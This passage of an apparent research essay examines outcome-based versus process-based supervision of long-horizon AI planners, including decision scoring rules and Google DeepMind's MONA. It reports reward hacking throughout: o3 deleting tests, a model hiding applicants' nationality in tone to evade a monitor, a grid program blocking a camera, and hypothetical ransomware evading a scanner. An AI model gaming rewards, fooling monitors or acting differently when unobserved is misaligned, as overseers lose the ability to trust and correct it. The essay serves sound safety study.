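Training also needs results to arrive one after another, because the planner has to apply what it learned from one set of results before it can learn from the next. If each step took 18 months, the 100 training steps used for Goel and colleagues' main results would take 150 years, no matter how many projects ran at once.

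Profit is even noisier than success or failure. Showing that the licensed membrane plan succeeds more often than the new one (43% against 21%) would take about 67 runs of each plan, while showing that the new one earns more on average would take about 710. The new membrane's profit ranges from a $1.5 million loss to a $12 million gain, but the two plans' average profits differ by only $0.6 million.

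These standards are stricter than training requires. After ten runs of each approach, the one with a 55% chance of success would be ahead of the one with 45% about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. A planner that shifts slightly towards whichever is ahead will therefore improve on average. It can also combine lessons from different products, since retail chains probably fill their shelves on a similar schedule for kettles and filters. But even weak evidence has to come from finished projects, and a company that finishes three a year will need decades to collect a hundred.

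### Which choice earned the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which choices led to a result. It gets harder as plans get longer, because more happens between a choice and the final measurement.

Suppose hiring a second chemist raises the membrane's chance of working from 50% to 60%. If the company measured success when the laboratory finished its work in month seven, it would need about 385 projects with the extra chemist and 385 without to detect the benefit. If it instead measured the whole plan's success in month eighteen, it would need nearly 1,600 projects of each kind. The pilot line and the retail launch would fail as often as before, so the chemist would raise the plan's chance of success only from 21% to about 25%. If the plan had three more stages, each with a 70% chance of success, the company would need about 5,500 projects of each kind.

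A planner trained on outcomes may learn the wrong lesson from a single project. When a product launch fails because retailers' shelves are full, training also makes the planner less likely to hire a chemist, even though hiring one was a good decision. These mistakes average out over enough projects, but a planner that makes thousands of choices over 18 months gets only one number to judge them all by.

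Developers can reduce the problem with a value function, a model that predicts the final result from the situation partway through. A step then earns credit if the predicted result improves after it. A working membrane in month seven would raise the filter plan's predicted chance of success from 21% to 42%, so the laboratory's choices could earn credit even if the launch later failed.

However, this prediction is itself a forecast, and the model has to learn it from the same scarce results. The developer has partly brought back the task that outcome-based supervision was supposed to avoid. (Rewarding the membrane test directly would be quicker, but an early measure may be a poor substitute for the late one.)

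### Plans that nobody carries out

A company sees results only for the plans it chooses, so a judge who learns from results never learns about the plans she rejected.

Suppose a company repeatedly chooses between developing a component and licensing one, and success is worth the same either way. Developing succeeds 40% of the time and licensing 30%, but the judge forecasts 20% for developing and 30% for licensing. The company follows the higher forecast and licenses every time. After 100 projects, about 30 have succeeded, as the judge predicted, so her forecasts look accurate. But her forecast for developing is still 20 points too low, and the company has missed about ten successes.

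If she had made the opposite mistake and forecast 50% for developing, the company would have gone ahead, and she would have learned of her error from the results. Experience therefore corrects excessive optimism more reliably than excessive pessimism. The Bing managers who gave the ad-headline idea a low priority learned of their mistake only because an engineer tested the idea anyway.

Rewarding the judge for accuracy can make matters worse, because she can influence which of her forecasts the company tests. Suppose the company gives her a Brier score, where lower is better, for her forecast about the plan it carries out. Even if all her forecasts are correct, she should expect a score of about 0.25 for the licensed membrane, 0.17 for the new one and 0 for a plan that is certain to fail. Her best strategy is to recommend the hopeless plan and correctly predict its failure. Oesterheld and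 Conitzer give a similar example in *Decision Scoring Rules*. An AI judge could learn this strategy from its rewards without intending to deceive.

The incentive remains when a company pays experts only for improving an existing forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to contribute agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

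If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She can then expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, while the company's chance of making a profit falls from 40% to 33%.

### Choosing at random

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) had already proposed a remedy. The company chooses an option at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the expert's score by the chosen option's probability.

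Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. The expert's score for the less likely option is then multiplied by ten, which exactly offsets the 10% chance that the company chooses it. She can now expect to gain 2/9 of a point by honestly correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will probably choose wind. Lying about wind no longer increases that gain, and it lowers her score by an average of 0.32 points because the company might choose wind. Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring scheme can make honesty about every option the expert's single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

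Choosing at random also supplies some of the missing results. If the company developed its own component in 10 of the 100 projects, it would see about four successes, while the judge's forecast of 20% implied two. This would only hint at her mistake, since four or more successes would still occur about 12% of the time if the true rate were 20%.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes carry out a plan it believes is worse. With the two membranes, a 10% chance of choosing the licensed one costs about $60,000 per decision on average, which might be a reasonable price for better forecasts. Giving the same chance to a plan that is certain to lose $1.5 million would cost about $280,000.

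Lower chances reduce this problem, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that they also make experts' rewards vary widely and expose the company to large losses. At a 1% chance, scores are multiplied by 100, so a forecast that would normally earn a $1,000 bonus could earn $100,000.

The managing director would also have to follow the draw when it picked the worse plan. That is easy for a website change that the company can reverse in an hour, but it is hard to imagine a city building the less useful of two railways because of a random draw. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same scaled scores to AI agents, but in problems where they choose repeatedly and see the result of each choice, which is much easier to arrange than a series of 18-month projects.

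Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choice by giving the judge a share of the profits. With a 1% share, she would expect about $13,000 from the new membrane and $7,000 from the licensed one, so she would honestly recommend the new one. If the company also lets her buy more shares at rising prices, she will keep buying until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth, which reveals her estimate of the plan's average result.

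Profit shares have limits too. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme rewarding honest recommendations can't also reward the expert for accurately forecasting other features of the recommended plan, such as how widely its results might vary. Experts also can't hold a stake that pays out if the project fails. The company still learns nothing about the plans it rejects, and the judge's reward comes as late as the planner's and depends as much on luck.

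Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. This removes their incentive to influence the decision, but it doesn't show what the rejected plan would have done. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats these schemes as interchangeable ways of scoring advice against an outcome that the advice didn't determine. Sometimes there is a simpler way to get such outcomes. The filter company could test samples of both membranes in hard water, regardless of which one it later sells.

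### Learning from trials in the world

Outcome-based supervision exposes people to the planner's mistakes, because the planner learns from a plan only after it is carried out. If it chooses a water-treatment membrane that lets contaminants through, customers drink the contaminated water before the planner receives a lower reward.

Some failures are so harmful that even one trial is too risky. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and then observe whether it does. They have to study something else, such as the system's honesty, and judge whether that is informative about how it would behave.

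A planner can also reach a good measured result by unwanted means. If the target is to sell 100,000 filters at a profit by month eighteen, the planner could persuade retailers to order far too many by promising to refund them in month nineteen. The accountant's figures for month eighteen would be correct, and training on them would make the planner more likely to use the same trick again.

AI systems already do similar things when they write software. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes that models engage in reward hacking on the kinds of coding task that AI research depends on. A comment on the essay gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which deleted the tests a program was supposed to pass instead of fixing the program.

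The commenter, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, was more optimistic about measuring results. He argued that people eventually notice that the program doesn't work, and a supervisor who waits until then can withhold the reward. In *Reward button alignment*, he imagines a scheme that wouldn't require him to have any skill at judging an AI system's plans. He would give the system $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if he could later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After withdrawing the money, he would wait a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants looked for lawbreaking and other "funny business".

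Waiting a year would reveal the refunds promised to retailers, but might not reveal a membrane that slowly releases a harmful chemical. It would also make results even scarcer, since each filter project would take 30 months to produce a reward. In the comments on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critic of Byrnes's idea objected that relying on people to check the results is slow and expensive and removes much of the value of automation.

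Byrnes himself calls the reward button a "terrible plan". A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to manipulate him or seize the button than to do the work, and if it succeeded, he could no longer correct it by withholding the reward. Process-based methods such as MONA are meant to remove the incentive for such tricks instead of catching them afterwards.

### Whether skill transfers from short tasks

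Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on long-horizon rewards, even where success is easy to measure. A company can eventually find out whether a strategy made money, but he points out that examples are scarce and that training on them can take a lot of serial time. A hundred training steps, for example, could take 150 years. He thinks good evaluation is crucial to automating long-horizon work and expects companies to put a lot of effort into it.

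Byrnes replied that people reached the Moon without training on Moon landings, using the same kind of brain that humans had had for thousands of years. He argued that if scarce rewards made long-horizon success impossible, nobody could decide to make $1 billion and then do it.

*Reward button alignment* compares people with AlphaZero, a program that needs millions of rewards to become very good at the board game Go. The people who went to the Moon needed only to expect that success would bring them something they wanted, such as status or a secure job, and then they worked out how to get there. Similarly, one enjoyable meal at a restaurant gives someone a reason to return, and they already know how to book a table and find a bus route around the roadworks.

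So a few rewards may be enough to give a capable planner a goal, while teaching a system to plan may take far more. In a discussion soon after o3's release, Byrnes accepted that nobody had yet invented reinforcement learning methods that produce systems able to carry out unfamiliar long-term plans on the first attempt. He and Carlsmith could both be right, because Byrnes's reply was mainly about the systems he expects, whereas Carlsmith's concern applies to the training methods that developers have.

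The Moon landing is also a weaker example of success without practice than it first appears, because astronauts in NASA's Gemini programme had practised docking in Earth orbit, and the crews of Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 had flown to the Moon and back without landing. The engineers had worked for years on smaller problems with quicker results. People who run research projects well have usually completed a few of similar length, and students who have written only short essays often struggle with their first long one. Still, a few projects are far fewer than 390, so people must transfer a great deal from other experience.

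If AI systems can do the same, a developer could train a planner on tasks that produce results within hours and then give it an 18-month project. Some recent evidence is encouraging. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from the research organisations Epoch AI and METR. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to complete a task that the two organisations estimated would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

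That task required a lot of work, but the result arrived the same day. *Takes on Automating Alignment*, which also discusses MirrorCode, notes that AI models seem especially good at long tasks with quick feedback. A programmer can run and correct code within minutes, but the filter company has to wait until next year to learn whether shoppers still buy its filters. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that AI systems can sustain long pieces of work, but weak evidence that they can make plans whose results take a long time to arrive.

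Some skills probably transfer better than others. A planner that has learned to schedule work and find faults in software may use those skills on a longer project, but it would have had little chance to learn how a competitor responds to a new product over a year. Bad habits may also transfer. A planner that learned to delete inconvenient tests in software might leave an unfavourable hard-water test out of its report.

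Developers could measure transfer before relying on it. Carlsmith describes a similar approach for physics problems, which is to train a system on the easiest level, test it on the next, and use the result as evidence of how it would do on a third level, where nobody can check the answers. For plans, a developer could train one planner on week-long projects and compare it with one without that training on three-month projects. If their success rates were 40% and 20%, about 80 projects per planner would usually be enough to detect the difference, and running them all at once would take three months instead of 18.

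The test would be less informative about problems that appear only later, such as a competitor's price cut in month 16. Carlsmith also warns that this approach fails if a system deliberately misleads its testers. A planner that avoided tricks on three-month projects because it predicted that someone would check its work might use them on an 18-month project if it predicted that nobody would check.

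## Supervising planners by process

A supervisor can avoid the 18-month wait for a result, and the cost of collecting it, by rewarding the planner for steps that look right when it proposes them. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued that supervising AI systems this way also removes their incentive to tamper with the measurement of results, because their reward doesn't depend on it.

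Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people already trust a lot of work before seeing how anything similar turned out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it in space. But they had also tested many of those parts on Earth, so some of their trust came from results. The telescope launched more than a decade later than NASA first planned, so understanding the steps didn't help much with forecasting the schedule.

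To supervise an AI system like this, developers have to divide a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought's example is finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. The system searches for studies, checks whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest. A person can quickly demonstrate or check any of these steps. Some parts of the filter plan can also be separated this way, such as testing a membrane sample in hard water, but deciding whether to enter the filter market can't, because that depends on how everything else turns out.

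### A business adviser in three forms

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe three ways to build an AI system that advises a business:

| Form | How developers train the adviser | What it would do for the filter company |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Reward decisions that look good in hindsight, according to profits or other long-term results | Repeat whatever made earlier launches profitable |
| Process-based | Teach it to imitate actions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and give her AI tools for a thorough assessment | Propose what the managing director would approve after a careful review |
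| In between | Teach it to imitate actions that people chose in advance, then let a prediction of long-term results choose between similarly good ones | Let a profit forecast choose if she finds both membranes equally acceptable |

Ought expects most real systems to fall in between. In the intermediate form, the forecast is used only to choose between options she judges about equally good, so a trick such as promising retailers refunds in month nineteen would have to look acceptable to her before the forecast could count in its favour. But the forecasting model has to be trained on the same scarce results as an outcome-based adviser, and choosing by its forecasts will tend to select options it overestimates.

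Ought also concedes that developers can almost always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end outperformed systems that people had built from understandable parts. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that one part of a process-based system could reject any change that made the other parts harder to understand. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay asked why a company would want such a safeguard despite strong pressure to improve results. Someone replied that a system trained only on results might fail in unfamiliar conditions, which would worry the company too.

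Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, doubted that process-based systems are easier to understand. He thought he could predict a system's behaviour more easily from the outcome it was trained for than from thousands of lines of human-written code, so he suggested that supervisors might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome well. The refund trick partly supports him. Anyone who knew that the target was sales by month eighteen could have guessed that the planner would try to bring sales forward, but it would have been harder to guess exactly how.

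### Approving reasoning and approving actions

A step can be a piece of reasoning or an action. A supervisor can immediately check a planner's claim that 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.21, but whether she should approve its proposal to order machinery in month seven depends on what happens afterwards.

The best-known research on process-based supervision concerns mathematical reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school-level problems. Models rewarded only for correct final answers got about as many answers wrong as models given feedback on each step, and they needed fewer labels. But these models more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0%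 in the best earlier work.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a judge on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps and had it choose the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on final answers.

Later developers found cheaper ways to get similar signals. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, has a model finish a solution many times from the same step and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had also tried rewarding steps, but found that they were hard to define and check, and that using a learned judge of steps encouraged reward hacking.

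In theory, too, step-by-step rewards may have less of an advantage than they seem to. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning only from the total reward needs at most polynomially more data, as the number of steps grows, than learning from a reward for each step, provided that the data cover the relevant choices well enough. If the extra factor were the square of the number of steps, a 12-step plan would need 144 times as much data. A computer can easily generate that many more maths solutions, but a company that finishes three projects a year can't run 144 times as many.

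In that comparison, the step rewards add up to the final result, so both signals measure the same thing at different levels of detail. But a supervisor approves steps in advance, and her judgment may not match the result. The equivalence therefore doesn't show whether approving the filter plan's steps would work as well as measuring its profit.

Jia and colleagues also proved that the best reward for a step is how much it improves the expected final result. In mathematics, developers can estimate this by completing the same partial solution a thousand times. Nobody can complete the filter project a thousand times from month seven, so somebody has to predict the improvement instead.

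*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* describes using this kind of supervision for safety and treats an AI system's thinking differently from its acting. One of the main parts of the approach is isolating the system while it thinks, which limits what it can do before anyone has reviewed its proposal. According to a note from January 2025, the idea is now also called MONA.

### How MONA works

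In *MONA*, Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA) as a way to stop AI systems from learning multi-step tricks, even ones the supervisor can't recognise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a planner to choose the step with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A step that earns nothing now can therefore be worth taking if it leads to a large reward later.

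MONA trains the planner to choose the step with the highest

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much the step improves the project's prospects. She can base it on the planner's explanation, a panel of experts or months of research, but not on the step's later results. Training on each step also ignores the rewards for all later steps.

In the filter project, the planner might earn 100 points if the company sells 100,000 filters by month eighteen. In month fourteen, it can offer retailers an ordinary contract or add a clause promising refunds in month nineteen. With no discount, the rewards might look like this:

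| | Ordinary contract | Contract with refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the sales target | 60% | 95% |
| Average reward in ordinary training | 60 | 95 |
| Supervisor's approval in month fourteen | 60 | 50 |

Under ordinary training the planner learns to promise refunds, but under MONA it learns to offer the ordinary contract, even though the supervisor may not have realised that the refund clause was a trick. She marked the clause down only because it gave retailers something for no reason she could see.

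However, she might rate steps only by their effect on the target. If she also noticed that refunds would bring sales forward, she would give the clause a score of 95, and the planner would learn the same trick under MONA. Her approval has to reflect what the company wants, which includes not paying for returned filters in month nineteen.

Rewarding individual steps doesn't remove the incentive for such tricks if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. A planner might hire a lenient tester in month three because the tester's reports will win approval in month six. In ordinary training, that later approval makes the planner more likely to hire such a tester again, even though the supervisor approves each step separately. With MONA, the planner is rewarded for the hire only if it looks useful to the supervisor in month three.

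### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings designed to make reward hacking possible. They gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards in the main comparison, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

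After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model wrote tests that were correct but almost useless. When it was asked for a program to sort a list, it tested the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ten times and wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

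In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on its own summary. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so a model that used only cash flow could average 0.4 points per decision.

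The ordinary model scored nearly perfectly while receiving almost no penalties. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, in a more negative tone than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

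In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone. This suggests that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that the monitor didn't cause it to hide nationality.

The third setting was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The program was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would see the box and end the game. But each box earned a point, so a program could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Ordinary training taught the program to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in a single box. MONA could also train a program to stop blocking the camera if it had always done so at first.

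These results show that cutting off later rewards can prevent a trick that the supervisor doesn't detect. They are much weaker evidence about long-horizon plans, since the language-model tasks had only two steps and each game had at most 50 moves. Farquhar and colleagues also left out a fourth setting, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude in auctions, because the bidders never consistently colluded.

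### How the supervisor decides what to approve

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the filter project, they would look like this:

| Basis for approving a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts how she would finish the project herself after this step | She rejects steps that she couldn't follow up |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the planner continues | Her prediction may be wrong |
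| She asks a prediction market or a research team | They may predict that a trick will succeed without telling her that it is one |
| She finishes the project herself in a simulation | The planner may nudge her into completing a trick |
| The planner finishes the project in a simulation | It learns any trick that works in the simulation |
| The planner finishes the real project, and she uses the result | This is the same as ordinary training |

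The MONA paper expects the second option to be right most often, on the grounds that evaluating plans is easier in practice than generating and carrying them out. It offers no evidence for this claim, which matters a great deal for MONA. The first option depends less on the claim, but a planner that proposed only what the managing director could finish herself would be of limited use to her.

The loan experiment shows how approval can fail when it depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make each loan decision from the summary, and used the copy's success as the approval. The model in training learned to put nationality back into the tone of its summaries, because this led the frozen copy to the right decision.

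Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how approval works in the grid game when an imperfect learned judge gives it. He first checked the original data. After ordinary training, the program blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. These figures come from Farquhar and colleagues' own files, so they don't independently confirm the result.

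In new experiments, Heath replaced the exact approval with predictions from two simple models. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it would lead to the trick. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the program never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

Heath notes that a program that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions once. With more training, it might have learned the task or rediscovered the trick. The second model also relied on prior knowledge of the trick, while MONA's main attraction is that the supervisor doesn't need any. The result shows that preventing a trick is much easier than getting useful work done, but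 it doesn't show whether a learned judge would be safe.

### Approval is a forecast

Under MONA, the supervisor still faces the difficulty of judging plans in advance, because approving a step for its long-term value requires predicting its long-term effects. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that approval is mostly about evaluating the long-term impact of an intermediate action.

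Dividing a plan into steps doesn't necessarily shorten the forecast either. In month one, the managing director has to look 18 months ahead to decide whether hiring a second chemist is worthwhile. By month fourteen, she only has to look four months ahead, and she already knows whether the membrane works. Judging steps is easier than judging the whole plan at the start mainly because later judgements can use what happened earlier.

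In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single actions are easier to evaluate for a different reason. A planner has fewer opportunities to mislead a supervisor in one step than in a hundred, and one step is less likely to create a situation no human has seen before. Their argument is a good reason to expect fewer tricks, but not better forecasts of whether shoppers will buy the filter.

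MONA's guarantees depend on accurate forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best plan if the approval for each step exactly equals the step's expected value when the best planner does the rest. If the approval instead equals the expected value when a particular expert does the rest, the MONA planner does at least as well as that expert. At the filter company, a managing director who could perfectly predict how her staff would finish the project after any step could therefore train a planner to match or beat them.

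No supervisor predicts perfectly, and small errors can add up. If each of her estimates is within 1 percentage point of the true chance of success, the planner may choose a step up to 2 points worse than the best one. Over 12 decisions, this could lower the chance of success by as much as 24 points. Errors often do less harm than this. For example, rating every option 20 points too high does no harm, because the planner still learns to choose the best one.

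MONA also doesn't stop the planner from exploiting a supervisor's consistent biases, as planners did with the judges that scored whole plans. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long programs removed the advantage of doing this, so it didn't become the model's main strategy.

In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The program then had to consider more future rewards to do the task well, which also gave it more opportunity to learn the trick. With very large errors, it blocked the camera more often than with no approval. A poor judge can therefore make a planner less safe as well as less useful.

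A reader commenting on the blog post worried that training would produce actions that impressed the judges but achieved nothing. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the post, replied that mistakes needn't ruin a plan. A supervisor might wrongly approve clicking on a restaurant's menu when the planner should be booking a table, but she would then approve going back and clicking on the right link. This works for a restaurant booking because going back takes a second, but the managing director might not realise that she had approved the wrong membrane until the company had spent seven months developing it.

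Another reader asked whether MONA planners only learn to do what the judge would have done anyway. In the programming and loan experiments, performance improved during training even on measures that weren't part of the reward, so the models were learning something useful. But some of the rewards came from passing tests and making correct loan decisions, which makes the experiments weak evidence about planners that learn only from a judge's opinion of their steps.

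MONA removes the training pressure to set up a later reward, but not the pressure to win immediate approval. It also can't guarantee that a planner will have no long-term aims of its own, since a model might acquire them from earlier training. A harmful plan might also happen to consist of steps that each look best to the supervisor.

### Running the code or reading it

The main practical objection is that a supervisor who ignores results will train a worse planner. *Mechanism 1*, a reply to Barak and Edelman's essay on long-term planning, compares two ways to train an AI system to write software for a business. In the first, a reviewer reads the code, asks the system to explain its decisions and evaluates everything on paper. In the second, the business runs the code, monitors resource use and sees what users say in the first hour.

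According to the reply, running an engineer's code is extremely helpful for evaluating it, and becomes more important as the engineer gets better and the reviewer becomes less able to judge the engineer's decisions. So process-based supervision may be at its greatest disadvantage when the planner is much more capable than the supervisor, which is also when its safety benefits matter most.

The same reply warns against relying on results. A system rewarded for good reports in the first hour might learn to fake user complaints or delete logs. If the company discovers this a month later and trains against it, the system may stop tampering, or may learn to tamper only in ways nobody will notice within a month. Learning to avoid detection for that long would give it a reason to plan further ahead, although the company only wanted working code. The author's wild guess was a 40% chance of a significant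 tampering problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

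They accept this loss when the measured result is a poor guide to what people want and they can't be confident of spotting harmful steps. In Go, the result is exactly what the players want, so there is no reason to give up such moves. Profit in month eighteen is less reliable because a planner can raise it with refunds or a cheap membrane that leaks chemicals. A company that cared only about profit might still prefer ordinary training, since most strange but profitable ideas would be harmless.

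Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet in the AI systems of early 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues advised better monitoring for those systems before resorting to MONA. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training. They imagine an AI system that learns to make money by sending ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A simple scanner might catch it at first. If the developers then penalise whatever the scanner catches, the system may learn to compress the harmful code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which kills some bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

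Supervising by process need not rule out running code. Shah recommends letting the supervisor see the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. The managing director could count a week-long hard-water test as part of a single step and approve the membrane after seeing the result. She couldn't do the same with the month-eighteen sales, because a step that long would give the planner plenty of opportunity for tricks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the supervisor can evaluate accurately, but small enough that the planner can't do unacceptable harm within it.

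### People who answer for their methods or their results

Organisations also have to choose whether to assess employees by their process or their results. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) asked people to make probability judgements. Some expected to answer for how they reached their judgements, and others for how accurate the judgements were. Expecting to answer for the procedure improved the judgements in some respects, but expecting to answer for accuracy didn't.

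A much longer study found the opposite. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which made others more accurate. Answering for both had some of the advantages of each.

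The difference may be that the tournament forecasters could learn from results, since questions kept closing over the ten months. Pressure to be accurate helps people less when they never find out where they went wrong. A planner that completes one project every 18 months rarely gets that feedback, so the tournament is weaker evidence for outcome-based supervision of long plans than it first appears.

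Neither study can show whether outcome-based supervision encourages tricks, because the participants couldn't change the events they were predicting, whereas a planner can, as the refund clause shows.

Holding experts accountable for their actions can also make them conform. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who wants to appear able. In the model, an employer can be worse off if she sees the expert's actions as well as their results, because the expert then has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do.

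A simplified example shows how this could happen at the filter company. Suppose licensing a membrane is better than developing one in 70% of cases. Half of all advisers always pick the better option, the other half guess at random, and no adviser knows which kind she is. Able advisers then recommend licensing 70% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. A managing director who sees only the recommendation should put the chance that the adviser is able at 58% if she recommends licensing and 38% if she recommends developing.

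An adviser who wants to look able will therefore recommend licensing regardless of what her own information suggests. She will be right 70% of the time, whereas she would be right 75% of the time if she followed her information. The managing director also learns nothing about who is able, since every adviser says the same thing. If the managing director waited to see whether each recommendation was right, advisers would do best by following their own information.

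A planner that learns only from approval is under the same pressure. If the supervisor expects a competent planner to choose the licensed membrane, the planner may learn to propose it even when its analysis favours the new one. The supervisor can reduce this pressure by asking for the evidence behind each proposal and rewarding a convincing case for an unexpected choice. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that letting a planner explain itself before the supervisor decides can make it easier for the planner to get a bad step approved.

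## Carrying plans out in stages and judging again

A company can approve a plan one stage at a time. The managing director could pay for the laboratory work, see whether the membrane works, and only then decide whether to pay for a pilot line. Her judge decides before each stage whether it is worth its cost, knowing more each time, rather than deciding in month one whether to spend all the money.

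### What stopping early is worth

Suppose the filter company considers a more ambitious version of its plan, which ends with a factory. The laboratory work costs $1 million and has a 70% chance of success. The pilot line costs $3 million and has a 60% chance of working if the membrane works. The factory and launch cost $6 million and have a 50% chance of success if the pilot line works. The company earns $40 million if everything succeeds and nothing otherwise.

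The chance that all three stages succeed is 21%, so the plan brings in $8.4 million on average. If the company commits the full $10 million at the start, it loses an average of $1.6 million.

If it stops at the first failure, it always pays for the laboratory work, but it pays for the pilot line only 70% of the time and for the factory only 42% of the time. Its average cost, in millions of dollars, is

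1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.42 × 6 = 5.62

The plan now gains an average of $2.78 million. The membrane's chance of working hasn't changed, but the company no longer builds the factory if the membrane has already failed.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Working backwards shows what each decision requires. Once the pilot line works, spending $6 million gives a 50% chance of $40 million, so that position is worth $14 million. Before the pilot line, spending $3 million gives a 60% chance of reaching that position, so a working membrane is worth $5.4 million.

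| Stage | Cost | Estimated chance of success | Value of succeeding | Lowest chance that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $1 million | 70% | $5.4 million | 19% |
| Pilot line | $3 million | 60% | $14 million | 21% |
| Factory and launch | $6 million | 50% | $40 million | 15% |

A judge who gives the factory a 50% chance will therefore make the right decision even if the true chance is 20%. Committing everything at the start leaves much less room for error. The all-at-once plan makes money if its chance of success is above 25%, so a judge who estimates 21% when the true chance is 26% will wrongly reject it.

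If the judge is 10 percentage points too optimistic about every stage, the real chance of success is 12%. The staged plan would still gain about $0.2 million on average, while committing everything at once would lose $5.2 million.

In month one, the judge still has to think about the end of the plan, because the value of a working membrane depends on what the company can do with it. If success would bring in less than about $27 million, the laboratory work isn't worth starting.

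### Starting projects that will probably fail

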